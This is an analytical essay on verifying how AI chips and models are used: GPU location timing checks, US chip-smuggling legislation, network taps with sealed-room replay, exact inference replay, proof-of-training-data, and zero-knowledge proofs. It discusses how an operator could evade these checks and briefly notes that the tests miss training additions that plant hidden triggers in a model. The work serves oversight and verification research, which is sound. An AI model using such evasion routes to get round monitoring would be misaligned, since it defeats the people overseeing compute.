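Alpay and Alpay (2026), in *Unprivileged Topology Certificates for Cloud GPU Attestation*, tested the timing on rented machines without using a chip's secret key. Using 168 measurement points around the world, after discarding one that reported an impossible time, they placed an Nvidia B200 within 44 km of its claimed data centre and ruled out all 11 false locations they tried. They could place an older V100 only within 270 km because it had fewer measurement points nearby. With only 30 points, they could not rule out Reykjavik as the location of a machine in Sofia.

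The Foundation for American Innovation's *The Chip Security Act* says such checks are usually accurate to about 60 miles (97 km), and concludes that this identifies the country almost perfectly. That would be true for most countries, but Johor is just across a narrow strait from Singapore, so Malaysia couldn't rely on timing alone to show that a chip had really arrived from Singapore.

The signal has to pass through the server's software and the internet, both of which cause irregular delays. The verifier must allow some slack for these delays to avoid rejecting honest chips, and a cheat can exploit that slack by having a machine in Johor forward the question to a chip elsewhere. Rajaraman, Ladd and colleagues (2026), in *5G CATS*, multiply the slack by 100 km per millisecond to get the distance a cheat could hide. In their simulation of ordinary 5G mobile service, the slack was 39.28 milliseconds,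 or about 3,900 km, roughly the distance from Johor to Shanghai. They propose building a radio into the chip's package and using a faster class of 5G service, which reduced the slack to 2.6 milliseconds, or 260 km.

Even a good limit will sometimes reject an honest reply. Rajaraman and colleagues set theirs so that one honest reply in 1,000 fails, so about one of A's chips fails in every round. An earlier design erased a chip's key after a single failure, which at this failure rate would have erased the keys of 63 per cent of A's honest chips after 1,000 rounds. In the newer design, a failure only pauses the chip until it passes again, and the verifier investigates a chip after nine failures in 1,000 rounds. So far these results come only from simulations with one chip per radio cell.

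Anyone who extracts a chip's key can defeat the timing check, because a computer in Johor with a copy of the key can answer at once, wherever the chip is. Tee and Happel, in *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification*, therefore propose recognising a chip by small physical differences in its hardware. They re-identified chips with up to 100 per cent accuracy in small tests. Alpay and Alpay also told two chips apart without error, but the two were different products. A has 1,000 chips of the same model, which are harder to tell apart.

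The method is cheap and reveals little about A. Avellar and Grunewald cite estimates of under $1 million for the firmware and $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year for landmark servers. But it can't follow a shipment, because it works only after someone has installed the chip and connected it to a network. It also can't show who is using a chip remotely, which is the question in the Alibaba case.

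### The Chip Security Act

Members of the US Congress introduced the Chip Security Act in May 2025 to make exported AI chips harder to smuggle. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved it 42 to 0 in March 2026, according to ZDNet Korea's *칩 보안법, 美하원 외교위 통과...엔비디아·AMD에 '밀수방지' 의무화* (2026). Eastland reported in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales* that the chairman of the Senate Banking Committee agreed on 3 December to include the Act in the annual defence bill, the last approval congressional leaders needed. The Act had not become law by 4 December, but it probably will, because Congress has passed a defence bill every year for half a century.

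The Act wouldn't necessarily require location checks on the chips themselves. An earlier text, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Draft ANS for Chip Security Act* (2025), lists several acceptable methods, including periodic audits, certification by a US-headquartered company and timed signals to a landmark server. According to Eastland, the version in the defence bill would have the Commerce Department require either location tracking or inventory monitoring, so a company might comply by counting its chips.

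Rehman (2026), in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, quotes the committee's version as setting a deadline of one year after enactment. Rehman, who claims no legal expertise, objects that "periodic" audits needn't be random and could give a cheater time to move equipment. This objection seems fair, since a chip missing for most of the year could be back in its rack on the day of an announced visit.

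Chip companies opposed the bill partly on technical grounds. In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the bill's tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Representative Bill Foster, a co-sponsor, said Nvidia's representatives had told him privately that the company could do the tracking, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). They put nothing in writing, and Nvidia did not respond to requests for comment.

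On 30 November Nvidia announced that it would require "neoclouds" (companies that specialise in renting out AI chips) outside the United States to use Fleet Intelligence, a tool it had introduced as optional. Martin (2026), in *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling*, reports that the tool already monitors more than 100,000 chips. Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026) points out that Nvidia did not specify a start date, the chip models covered or the penalty for refusing.

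The requirement matters because the monitoring program runs on the operator's servers, and Rajaraman and colleagues note that an operator can disable or remove it. Under a condition of sale, Nvidia could treat a failure to report as a breach, much as the November export rule treats a data centre's refusal to answer as a red flag.

A location check for the government could work with only a chip's identity, the landmark and the time of the reply. Fleet Intelligence also sends readings of power, temperature, errors and activity to Nvidia, from which an analyst could estimate A's busy hours. Nvidia has published the program's code so that operators can see what it collects, but Voltgrid News found no statement on whether US officials would receive the data outside audits.

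Foster wants to go further, and told reporters that he plans a bill next year that would require advanced chips to have a licence to operate and to pass a licence check before they could connect. The Chip Security Act doesn't require remote shutdown. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund's *The Chip Security Act*, which supports the Act, quotes a clause saying that it may not be read as requiring a "kill switch or geofencing mechanism".

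### What G42 announced

In February 2026, G42, a technology group in Abu Dhabi, said it intended to develop a broader scheme that would give continuous, verifiable information about the location, control and authorised use of the advanced US chips in its data centres. The scheme would also use cryptography to track computing use down to the level of tokens, the small pieces of text that a language model reads and writes.

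If this works, it could cover more of a declaration than a location check does. A token count would help show how much inference A had done, but not for what purpose. The count could also give G42 an hourly record of A's business unless the framework reported only totals.

The announcement mostly describes intentions. It gives no test results, start date or number of enrolled chips, and it doesn't explain how the token tracking would work. G42 describes one part, its Regulated Technology Environment, as a set of security controls developed with the US and UAE governments, including staff screening, access limits and continuous logging. An auditor could inspect these familiar methods, but the operator still controls the evidence. The announcement gives customers and foreign governments no way to test the cryptographic part, so for now it is weak evidence of how anyone used the chips.

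### Chips that nobody enrolled

Attestation can produce strong evidence about the chips in a scheme, but only about those chips. A developer that wanted to cheat would naturally enrol the chips it uses for honest work and leave out the others. Suppose A's 1,000 enrolled chips all pass their checks and sign 90 days of perfect receipts for the chatbot. If A also trains a model on another 1,000 unenrolled chips, every receipt is still true.

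An enrolled chip can also stop reporting, and its owner may say that it broke, that the network failed or that it is in storage. An inspector can ask to see the chip, but that won't reveal what it did while it wasn't reporting. An authority could instead require the owner to report a fault within a day and keep the broken part for inspection. It could also use a power meter to check that the rack was off.

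The authority needs a list from outside the scheme to find chips that were never enrolled. The chip makers are the best source, because they know how many keys they put into chips. The authority could subtract the enrolled chips and those confirmed as destroyed from that total, then use sales records to look for the rest. At first the remainder would be very large, because it would include chips sold before the scheme began and chips bought by people with no duty to enrol. If A's second cluster used Huawei chips and Huawei had not joined the scheme, its chips wouldn't be in the remainder.

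## Evidence from recorded traffic and replayed samples

Attestation works only while the chips' keys stay secret. Another approach records the data entering and leaving the data centre, without changing the chips. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) proposes placing a device, called a tap, on every cable between a data centre and the outside world. The tap hashes all the traffic and sends the verifier only the hashes, while the provider keeps the traffic itself. Later the verifier picks hashes at random, and the provider must bring the matching data to a sealed room in its own building, where computers check the data and release only a verdict.

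The provider commits to its records before it knows which ones the verifier will pick, so it can't keep accurate records for the inspection and false ones for everything else. The approach suits a provider that would cheat only if it expected not to be caught.

A tap makes the results of secret work hard to take away, though it doesn't directly stop the work. If A secretly trained a model on 300 chips and sent the finished weights to its office, the verifier would already have the hashes of that transfer, and the provider would need a declared job that accounts for exactly those bytes.

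So far this is a design with cost estimates, and Cankaya and colleagues write that it still needs empirical validation. Their Python simulation handled about 39 megabits a second, whereas a typical link at the edge of a data centre carries 100 gigabits a second. They expect a demonstration device to cost about as much as employing a small team of engineers for a few months.

Some of the parts are in daily use elsewhere. The German stock exchange has used 60 network devices to copy and timestamp trading traffic, according to Cankaya's system overview. The overview also says that the engineering company Amodo Design was still working on taps, but that nobody had yet built a purpose-made circuit to clean outgoing packets.

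### One question about boots

Suppose a shopper asks A's chatbot one evening in November whether a pair of boots comes in size 42. The system overview follows a request of this kind from the tap to the verdict. With the packet counts that Cankaya and colleagues use as an example, the steps would be:

1. The question reaches the data centre, where a gateway removes the encryption that protected it on the internet. The tap is just behind the gateway and sees the question mixed with file transfers, maintenance traffic and other customers' messages.
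2. A's chips write an answer of 120 tokens, which leave one at a time in small packets. The tap hashes every 150 packets together, so one hash covers the whole answer about boots and the first 30 tokens of a reply about a late parcel.
3. The tap sends the hash to the verifier through an optical fibre. The provider gets a copy, computes the same hash from its own record and confirms that the tap sent nothing else.
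4. The provider stores both conversations. In an index called a manifest, it notes which job the hash belongs to. It also records the model, chips and software, and how many requests the chips processed together.
5. In January the verifier happens to draw this hash and sends a challenge into the sealed room over a link that carries light in only one direction.
6. The provider delivers the 150 packets, both questions, A's weights and the technical notes to the room.
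7. Three small computer clusters in the room each hash the packets and compare the result with the hash from November.
8. Each cluster runs the model on both questions and checks that it gives the recorded answers. Software can then check whether the work obeyed the rules, which may involve reading the text.
9. If the clusters agree, the room releases a verdict to both sides. If nothing is wrong, the verdict can consist of just the hash that the verifier asked about.

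The verifier never sees customer A's messages or the model weights, but the provider may see more than it does now. Cankaya and colleagues treat the owner of the chips and its customers as one side. In an ordinary rental, however, the provider can't read A's messages, and under this design it would hold an archive of them. If the traffic stays encrypted inside the building, the tap can hash the encrypted form, and A could perhaps keep the keys until someone challenges a record. The archive would still hold shoppers' addresses and complaints for as long as the verifier may ask for them, and keeping them that long would need a good reason under the European rule against keeping personal data longer than necessary.

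### What the hashes give away

A very short text can be recovered from its hash by guessing, just as a company registration number can. If each hash covered a single token, the verifier could hash all of the roughly 200,000 tokens in a typical model's vocabulary and look up every token of every answer. Cankaya and colleagues calculate that a machine as fast as a Bitcoin-mining chip could guess any sequence shorter than four tokens within a month. If the text makes sense and only about 1,000 tokens are likely at each point, the machine could guess sequences shorter than seven tokens. Hashing 150 packets together makes the answer about boots far too hard to guess.

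The number of hashes is harder to hide. If one hash arrives for every 150 packets, the verifier can count the hashes and estimate A's traffic. Releasing them in daily batches would still reveal at least as much as daily power totals do.

### Trust without a shared chip

Designers of nuclear information barriers struggled to build electronics that both sides would trust. The tap avoids this problem because each side has its own electronics and can watch the other side's. The only parts that both sides must trust are simple optical ones.

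The splitter is the most important of these. The simplest kind consists of two glass fibres fused so that light entering one continues into both. A splitter has no software or memory, and an inspector can examine it under a microscope.

The verifier supplies the processor that computes the hashes. The provider fears that this processor will leak A's secrets, so a splitter gives the provider a copy of everything the processor sends. The processor could still hide a message in the exact timing or colour of the light, so the provider's own relay converts each hash into an electrical signal and sends it on as new light at a time the provider chooses. Because the relay could change the hashes, a second splitter returns a copy of its output to the verifier's processor, which compares it with the hashes it sent.

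The provider might also try to hide information in outgoing packets, so the tap rewrites unused and random fields in the packet headers and evens out the timing. Some of those fields need random numbers. To prevent either side from choosing them, each side commits to a number before seeing the other's, and the tap combines the two.

The sealed room works on the same principle. The provider trusts one of its three clusters, the verifier trusts another, and a third party trusts the last. The clusters should come from different suppliers and share as little hardware and software as possible, because a flaw common to all three would make the comparison unreliable.

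Even so, replaying a large model takes powerful chips that nobody can fully inspect. Cankaya proposes putting a small, simple computer in charge of each powerful one. The simple computer passes on the question but withholds the recorded answer, so a tampered AI chip can't fake agreement with it.

Guards still have to make sure that no cable or radio link bypasses the tap and that nobody swaps the equipment. The room may hold only three racks, which makes it easier to guard than a whole data centre, but it needs stricter security because the verifier's machines process A's weights and customer data there. Cankaya warns that leaking even a few bits could matter. Baker and colleagues also consider a cluster at another site, where the verifier would secure the machines and the provider would control what leaves. That cluster could serve many data centres, but A's data would have to leave A's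 site.

### How many records to open

Suppose a share p of the records is false. A record picked at random is honest with probability 1 − p. If the verifier picks k records from a very large number, the probability that all of them are honest is (1 − p)ᵏ. The probability of finding at least one false record is therefore

1 − (1 − p)ᵏ.

Cankaya and colleagues use the example of 3,200 challenges when 0.1 per cent of the records are false. The probability of missing them all is 0.999³²⁰⁰, or about 4 per cent, so the verifier finds at least one with a probability of 96 per cent. With fewer challenges, confidence falls quickly:

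| Records opened | Chance of detection if 1% are false | Chance of detection if 0.1% are false |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 63% | 10% |
| 300 | 95% | 26% |
| 1,000 | More than 99.9% | 63% |
| 3,200 | More than 99.9% | 96% |
| 10,000 | More than 99.9% | More than 99.9% |

The formula doesn't include the total number of records, so checking A's 1,000 chips takes as many samples as checking 100,000 chips. The method therefore takes little work relative to the size of a very large site, and more relative to the size of a small one.

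However, p is the share of records that are false, and a serious violation may produce very few false records. Cankaya and colleagues assume that a chip can send 2,000 tokens a second and that each token takes up 200 bytes once packaged. At that rate, A's cluster would send about 3.1 million gigabytes in 90 days. A stolen file containing a secretly trained model of 140 gigabytes would be 0.0045 per cent of that total. If every byte had the same chance of selection, 3,200 challenges would have only a 13 per cent chance of hitting the file. The verifier would need about 67,000 challenges for a 95 per cent chance.

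The manifest could improve those odds if it had to label every large file transfer. The verifier could then challenge all of those transfers and randomly sample only the chatbot answers. A would have to disguise the model as millions of answers about shoes, each of which would fail replay if the verifier picked it.

A secret model that stayed in the building would send out no file, so Cankaya suggests an optional memory test. The verifier fills a machine's memory with random data and requests pieces of it at short notice. A machine that kept something else in memory couldn't return them in time. Filling the working memory of a group of connected servers would take tens of minutes. To Cankaya's knowledge, nobody had shown that a probe on the network could distinguish one server's memory from its neighbour's.

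### Disks for a year of conversations

Cankaya and colleagues estimate that a year of outgoing traffic from a site with 100,000 chips would fill 1,260 petabytes (1.26 billion gigabytes). Storing it would take 45,000 hard disks of 28 terabytes each. At about €500 per disk, the total is €22.5 million, which they put at less than 1 per cent of the cost of such a data centre. Scaled in proportion, A's 90 days of traffic would need about 111 disks, costing some €55,000.

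The figure is probably based on too much data, because it assumes that every token travels in its own 200-byte message, without compression. Cankaya and colleagues think that better data management could cut the volume by several orders of magnitude. However, the cost of storing a given amount of data is probably too low, because it covers only bare disks. It leaves out the servers that hold them, electricity and a second copy, which a careful provider would want because a lost record looks the same as a hidden one.

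The verifier would have less data to store. One hash per token would take up 200 petabytes a year at the large site, and one hash per 150 packets would reduce that to 1.3 petabytes.

### Why the same question can get two answers

Replay is complicated because a computer does not always give the same answer to the same question. *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) cites a test in which a large model answered one prompt 1,000 times and produced 80 different answers, even though it had no deliberate randomness because it always chose its most likely next token.

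The cause is rounding, which can make a sum depend on the order in which the numbers are added. Suppose a calculator keeps three digits and adds 100, 0.4 and 0.4. If it starts with 100 + 0.4, it rounds the result to 100, and adding the other 0.4 leaves it at 100. If it starts with 0.4 + 0.4, it gets 0.8 and then rounds 100.8 to 101. An AI chip adds thousands of numbers in parallel, in an order that depends on the chip, the software and the number of requests it is handling at once. The difference is usually too small to matter, but occasionally it changes which of two tokens the model picks, and the rest of the answer then differs.

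Cankaya (2026), in *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs*, found that most of this variation isn't random. When the type of chip, software, number format and division of work among chips were the same, repeated runs matched in every bit, except in a few programs where parts of the chip add to a shared total in whatever order they finish. *Signed but Steerable* (2026) reports a similar pattern for models that turn text into lists of numbers. Repeated runs were identical, but the results changed with the hardware and the number of texts processed together.

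### Exact replay

A provider that wants its work to be exactly repeatable has to record the type of chip, the exact weights, how it divided the model among chips, the software versions, and the batch size (the number of requests processed together). Only the batch size changes while the model runs, and recording it adds one whole number per step.

The content of the other requests made no difference in Cankaya's tests. To check the answer about boots, the sealed room needs the number of other shoppers A's chips were serving at that moment, but not their questions.

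Cankaya also wrote a program that imitates the chips' rounding on ordinary processors. It reproduced calculations that four types of Nvidia chip, including the H100, had performed for Qwen3-4B, a small language model. In one test it matched all 71 million intermediate numbers. A verifier could therefore check A's work without owning or trusting an H100.

The amount of computation needed is less certain. Cankaya considers 3,200 requests of 6,000 tokens each to a model that uses 100 billion weights for every token. Replaying them takes 3.8 × 10¹⁸ FLOP, which one H100 at 40 per cent utilisation could do in under three hours, or three large ordinary processors in a day. According to Cankaya, imitating the rounding would multiply the work by at least ten. A tenfold increase would still require only about 30 processors for a day. A specialist whom Baker and colleagues interviewed estimated that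 emulating AI chips multiplies the work by about 10,000, and at that rate the same sample would need tens of thousands of processors for a day. Imitating only the rounding should take much less computation than imitating a whole chip, but Cankaya's program is an unoptimised proof of concept, so the lower figure needs to be tested at full scale.

Exact replay could also expose a lie about how many chips did the work, which none of the evidence from contracts or bills could do. Suppose A runs its chatbot on 700 chips, trains a model on the other 300 and claims that all 1,000 served shoppers. It might declare that each chip handled 28 requests at once, when the true number was 40. A replay with 28 would usually give slightly different intermediate numbers from the original run, and a stored hash of some of the original numbers would reveal the mismatch.

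A could evade the check in several ways. Some neighbouring batch sizes gave identical results in Cankaya's tests, so a slightly false declaration might go undetected. Some newer software gives the same result at every batch size, which makes replay easier but removes the evidence of which batch size was used, so a rule might have to forbid such software. A could also declare the batch size truthfully but finish each answer sooner than it reports.

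Cankaya tested only inference on Nvidia hardware. The imitation program doesn't yet cover mixture-of-experts models, which use only part of their weights for each token. Most leading models are of this type. However, repeated runs of mixture-of-experts models on real chips usually matched.

### Replay that is close enough

Karvonen and colleagues accept small differences between the provider's output and the verifier's, and look for patterns in them. A chatbot normally chooses each token partly at random, so their method has the provider and verifier start the random-number generator from the same seed. Both should then make the same choices, and more than 98 per cent of tokens matched. For the rest, the method measures how far the provider's token was from being the verifier's choice and averages the result over many tokens.

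When the provider secretly compressed the weights to 4 bits each, 300 tokens were enough to tell the compressed model from the declared one almost perfectly. Detecting a subtler change to how the model stores its working memory took between 1,000 and 5,000 tokens.

Differences between honest machines can hide small changes to a model. Karvonen and colleagues could reliably detect the two slightest changes to one of their three models when the hardware matched, but not when they accepted several types of chip as honest. One honest program differed from the others about as much as a deliberate misconfiguration did, so someone would have to decide which software counts as honest before the checks begin.

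The experiments allowed a false alarm rate of 1 per cent. If a registry judged 3,200 of A's answers one by one at that rate, about 32 honest answers would fail. Cheating on 0.1 per cent of the 3,200 would add only about three more failures. The registry could pool many answers before reaching a verdict, or send the failed answers for exact replay.

### Proving what a model learned from

A's weekly refinement of its chatbot needs a different check because it produces a new set of weights. *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data* (Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud, 2023) introduced the term "proof-of-training-data" for any procedure that convinces a verifier of which data produced a model. The developer gives the verifier a transcript containing the data, the code and checkpoints, which are copies of the weights saved during training.

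A dishonest developer could invent a training transcript that ends in the right weights. To make this hard, Choi and colleagues derive the order of the training examples from a hash of the whole dataset. If the developer removed one conversation from the declared dataset, the order of all the others would change, and the checkpoints would no longer match the transcript. For a model trained from scratch, the hash also determines the random starting weights.

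The verifier then looks for signs of recent learning. A model predicts text unusually well just after training on it, but the effect fades. If A says it trained on Tuesday's conversations between checkpoints 4 and 5, checkpoint 5 should predict them better than checkpoint 4 does. Testing 1 per cent of the examples takes about 1.3 per cent of the computing used in the original training. If a result looks wrong, the verifier repeats that part of the training and compares the weights.

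In experiments, mostly on a model with 124 million weights, these tests exposed transcripts that joined two training runs, checkpoints that no training had produced, and runs that skipped some of the declared data. Undeclared data was harder to find. The memory test can't detect it, because the verifier doesn't know which examples to try. Repeating part of the training revealed it, but a developer who added a modest amount in only a few places would probably escape detection. The tests also miss small additions that plant a hidden trigger in a model.

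The method doesn't cover reinforcement learning, because nobody can fix the dataset in advance. That gap matters more now that developers rely heavily on it. The verifier also sees the data, code and weights. Choi and colleagues left confidentiality to later work, but suggested that a developer might disclose only hashes and bring the originals to a secured cluster, much as in the sealed room.

Where it works, proof-of-training-data shows how A made the model that it declared. It can't show that A made no other model.

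### What AFTUNE measured

In *Trusting What You Cannot See*, Jin, Zhang and colleagues (2026) built and tested AFTUNE, a system that applies commitments and sampling to fine-tuning, the further training of a finished model. The customer supplies the data and wants to check, without seeing the provider's weights, whether the provider trained the model as agreed. A registry could take the customer's place.

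AFTUNE divides training into blocks. A block might cover four of the model's layers for eight training steps. The provider saves the numbers that pass between blocks and sends the customer hashes of them. After training, the customer picks blocks at random, and a trusted execution environment on the provider's premises reruns them. Each block fits in the environment's protected memory, even if the whole model doesn't.

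| | Qwen3-14B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|
| Extra training time | 11–28% | 18–36% |
| Data stored for 2,048 training examples | 179–304 GB | 131–201 GB |
| Time to check one block | 30–122 seconds | 21–76 seconds |

Larger blocks slow the training less and need less storage but take longer to check. At the same rate, a million training examples for the larger model would need between 87 and 148 terabytes of storage, so recording all the training at a large site this way would cost far more than recording its outgoing traffic.

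The chance of detection depends on how many blocks the cheating affects. Jin and colleagues calculate that if a provider skipped a quarter of the steps, checking 5 per cent of the blocks would expose it 87 per cent of the time. If it altered a tenth of the weights at a single step, the customer would have to check half of all blocks for a 50 per cent chance of detecting it. A customer worried about one particular kind of cheating can improve the odds by choosing which blocks to check. In one case with 1,401 poisoned training examples, checking a tenth of the blocks where data enters would be enough for a 90 per cent chance of detection.

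For most kinds of cheating, Jin and colleagues expect no false alarms, because a hash either matches or doesn't. Comparing recalculated numbers, however, requires some tolerance for rounding. For inference in a common 16-bit format, the tolerance had to be so wide that a provider could hide harmful changes within it. They therefore recommend at least 32-bit numbers, which would double the memory needed for a 140-gigabyte model. Exact replay, as Cankaya describes it, might prevent providers from hiding such changes at 16 bits, but nobody has yet combined the two methods.

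AFTUNE is the most practical evidence so far that a provider can record its work and let someone check samples later with tolerable overhead. But it depends on trusted execution environments, and Jin and colleagues exclude attacks like those of 2025 from their study.

### When a check fails

A check in Cankaya's sealed room can fail in three ways. If the provider can't produce the data, or the data don't match the hash, the provider fails the challenge outright. If the replay gives a different answer, the provider may have lied about the work or its technical notes, or the equipment may have malfunctioned. If the three clusters disagree, no verdict leaves the room and the disagreement starts an investigation.

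None of these results proves that anyone cheated. A stray particle can flip a bit in memory, and checking software has bugs. The agreement would soon collapse if the authority treated every mismatch as a violation, but cheats would take advantage if it always accepted "technical fault" as an excuse. Cankaya therefore wants trials to find out how often systems fail when nobody is cheating, and a procedure, agreed in advance, that reveals more information step by step until the cause is clear. The design doesn't specify those steps. They would matter a great deal to A, because each one could bring an investigator closer to its customers' messages.

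Even a failure without a verdict can give the verifier information. The verifier's cluster has access to A's data and could signal what it finds by disagreeing on purpose, for example only when a particular shop's name appears in the conversations. Each deliberate fault can reveal one bit, the answer to one yes-or-no question, so twenty faults could identify one shop from a list of a million. Cankaya proposes that the two sides agree on how many faults to tolerate before they investigate the verifier's equipment as well.

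### Cables without a tap

A tap records only the traffic on the cables it is attached to. Cankaya and colleagues exclude undeclared data centres from their design, so a second rental in a building without a tap would go undetected, just as attestation does not cover unenrolled chips.

Size also affects what traffic a tap can capture. For inference, one tap can cover the traffic entering and leaving a group of a few hundred chips, so A's cluster might need three or four taps. A large training run exchanges data among all its chips, so the monitored area would have to include the whole cluster, or the verifier would need faster taps on the internal network. Cankaya lists the optical engineering for these faster taps as an open problem.

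To find hidden sites, Baker and colleagues suggest tracking random samples of chips from the factory to their destruction and checking each chip's location and owner. They think people with only a few chips could be exempt. Chips already sold are harder to track, because someone would have to work out where they went.

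## Cryptographic proofs and totals computed across providers

A zero-knowledge proof removes the need for the sealed room's trusted machine, which reads customer A's data on the verifier's behalf. Instead, A computes a result from its own records and sends the verifier a short file. The verifier then runs a public program that accepts or rejects the file.

*zkLLMPoT* (Liang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) lists the properties such a system needs. Completeness means that an honest verifier will accept A's statement if it is true and A follows the procedure. Soundness means that A has only a negligible chance of getting a false statement accepted. Zero knowledge means that the verifier learns only that the statement is true. A system can be complete in this sense even if A's declaration leaves out a second cluster.

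### Checking a sum without adding it up

A language model's computation consists mostly of sums of weights multiplied by inputs. To prove that such a sum is correct, A first rounds the model's numbers to integers, because proof systems calculate with integers modulo a large prime. It then commits to the weights and intermediate results so that it can later reveal the value at any position the verifier picks and prove that the value matches the commitment.

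Many systems prove long sums with the sumcheck protocol. *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (Xia, Xu and Wang, 2026) describes it as a series of short rounds that each halve the problem. Suppose A claims that four terms, 3, 1, 4 and 2, add up to 10.

1. A arranges the terms in two rows, with 3 and 1 above 4 and 2. The rows add up to 4 and 6. A sends the verifier the straight line through these two values, 4 + 2x, where x is 0 for the first row and 1 for the second.
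2. The verifier checks that 4 + 6 = 10. It then picks a random number, say 5, and puts it into the line, which gives 14.
3. A must now show that an imaginary row 5 adds up to 14. If each column continues in a straight line, row 5 contains 8 and 6. A sends the line through those values, 8 − 2y.
4. The verifier checks that 8 + 6 = 14, picks another random number, say 7, and gets −6.
5. A opens its commitment at row 5, column 7. The value there is −6, so the verifier accepts.

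If A had claimed 11, it would have needed a false line in the first step. Two different straight lines cross at most once, so a false line almost certainly gives the wrong value at a number A couldn't predict. A would then have to keep lying until it failed the check against the commitment. Real systems often pick the number from about 2²⁵⁶ possibilities, so it is very unlikely to fall where the lines cross. A sum of four terms takes two rounds, and a sum of a billion terms takes only 30.

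In a real model each term is a product, so curves replace the straight lines. Some steps, such as the one that turns a model's scores into probabilities, aren't sums. For these, the two sides agree on a table of inputs and correct outputs, and A proves that every pair it used is in the table. The lines in the example also reveal the row totals, so a zero-knowledge version hides those totals with random numbers.

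### What proofs cost in 2026

Researchers have built proofs for answers, fine-tuning steps and a finished model's test score. zkLLM (2024) proves a single pass of a model over a text. *DeepProve* (Gailly, Hishon-Rezaizadeh and colleagues, 2026) and the start-up Attestable prove a whole answer at once. VeriLoRA (2026) and *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* (2025) prove fine-tuning that trains a small add-on, called an adapter, and leaves the original weights unchanged.

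| System | What the proof covers | Size of model | Time to make the proof | Time to check it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| zkLLM | One pass over 2,048 tokens | 13 billion weights | 803 seconds | 2.4 seconds for a model with 7 billion weights |
| Gailly and colleagues | A whole answer | 124 million and 270 million weights | 174 and 86 tokens a minute | 1–3.7 seconds |
| Attestable | A whole answer | 31 billion weights | 53 tokens a second | 0.2–0.6 seconds |
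| VeriLoRA | One fine-tuning step | 3–13 billion weights | 122–249 seconds | 14–31% of the proving time |
| *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* | One fine-tuning step | An adapter on a larger model | 17–31 seconds | 0.2 seconds for a whole run |
| Liang and colleagues | A finished model's score on 512 tokens | 13 billion weights | 131 seconds for the main operations | Under 0.5 seconds |

The proofs are small enough to send by email. zkLLM's proofs are under 200 kilobytes, Attestable's are 4.4 to 7.9 megabytes, and a proof for a whole fine-tuning run is 4.1 megabytes.

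Generating a cryptographic proof takes far longer than the computation it verifies. The pass that zkLLM proved in 803 seconds needs about 5.3 × 10¹³ FLOP. The A100 it ran on could do that work in under half a second at 40 per cent utilisation, so the proof took nearly 2,000 times as long. Xia and colleagues put the ratio for a VeriLoRA step at about 1,000. One reason is that AI chips are designed for 8-bit and 16-bit numbers, while many proof systems use 256-bit ones. The prover also has to account for every intermediate result. For one fine-tuning step on a model with 7 billion weights, these results and the other working data total 2.9 terabytes, and the program can run on one chip only because it handles the layers one at a time.

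Attestable's August 2026 result is by far the fastest. noze's *Zero-knowledge proofs over inference* points out that it works for conversations of up to 16,000 tokens, a sixteenth of what the model can handle. By 12 August the company had not named its proof system or published anything that would let outsiders repeat the test. A registry would need both, because a flaw in the proof system could let A prove false statements.

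If each of A's 1,000 chips writes two 120-token answers a second, proving every answer at Attestable's speed would take about 4,500 more H100s. A could instead prove a random sample. One H100 could prove 3,200 answers in about two hours. At zkLLM's speed, an A100 would need a month to prove 3,200 passes. Proving a sample is therefore already practical, at least for a model of 31 billion weights, though replay still takes less compute.

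A faster method gives up some confidentiality. In *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026), the provider hashes all the intermediate results in about 6 milliseconds and reveals only those on a path through the model. The verifier checks them in 12 milliseconds. The proof also includes the weights on that path, so the verifier sees a small part of the model each time. *NanoZK* (2026) keeps the weights hidden and saves time by proving each layer separately, so that many machines can work in parallel.

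If A's chips use 16-bit numbers with fractions and the proof uses integers, rounding makes the proof cover a slightly different model from the one A ran for the shoppers. The two models may produce different words. A could avoid this by running the rounded model for shoppers too, if its answers are good enough.

### From a training step to a training run

Early proofs of training covered very small models. The survey *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) credits Sanjam Garg and colleagues with formulating the idea, which they tried on logistic regression, a simple statistical method. VeriML took 16.7 seconds to prove a calculation that normally took 1.5 seconds, according to *A Framework for Cryptographic Verifiability of End-to-End AI Pipelines* (2025). Kaizen, from 2024, needed about 15 minutes to prove each training step of the image classifier VGG-11, so 10,000 steps would take about 104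 days.

ZkAudit, also from 2024, has two steps. The developer first commits to the training data and the weights, and proves that training on that data produced those weights. An auditor can later ask questions about either that weren't planned before training, such as how many of the training conversations mention a particular brand, and the developer answers each with another proof.

Proofs of fine-tuning are now practical for small jobs. If A's weekly refinement of its chatbot takes 1,000 steps and trains only an adapter, the method in *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* would need five to nine hours on a few chips, so A could send the registry a proof every week.

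Cryptographic proofs of training a large model from scratch are still impractical. Baker and colleagues reported an estimate that proving all the work would multiply the cost of training by about 500,000. In *Zero knowledge verification for frontier AI training is possible*, Peigné-Lefebvre, Nguyen and Wang propose to avoid most of that cost by proving only random samples. Before training, A would commit to its data, its starting weights and a private description of the procedure. During training, the chips would hash some intermediate results, and taps between the servers would hash the traffic. The verifier would then pick random steps, and A would rerun them on its own chips and prove that the results match the hashes.

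A makes all the other commitments, so without the taps it could invent a training run whose numbers were all consistent but which never ran on any chip.

The design could also prove that A's computing stayed below the limit it declared. Each proof adds the step's FLOP to a running total and shows that the total is still below the limit. A registry could thus learn that A used less than 10²⁵ FLOP without seeing the model's design. If A used a larger model than it declared, the model wouldn't fit the committed description. Undeclared data wouldn't match the committed dataset, and undeclared steps would create traffic that the taps count.

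The zero-knowledge proof replaces the sealed room, but sampling still has its weaknesses. If A falsified one step in a million, 1,000 random checks would have about a 1 in 1,000 chance of finding a falsified step.

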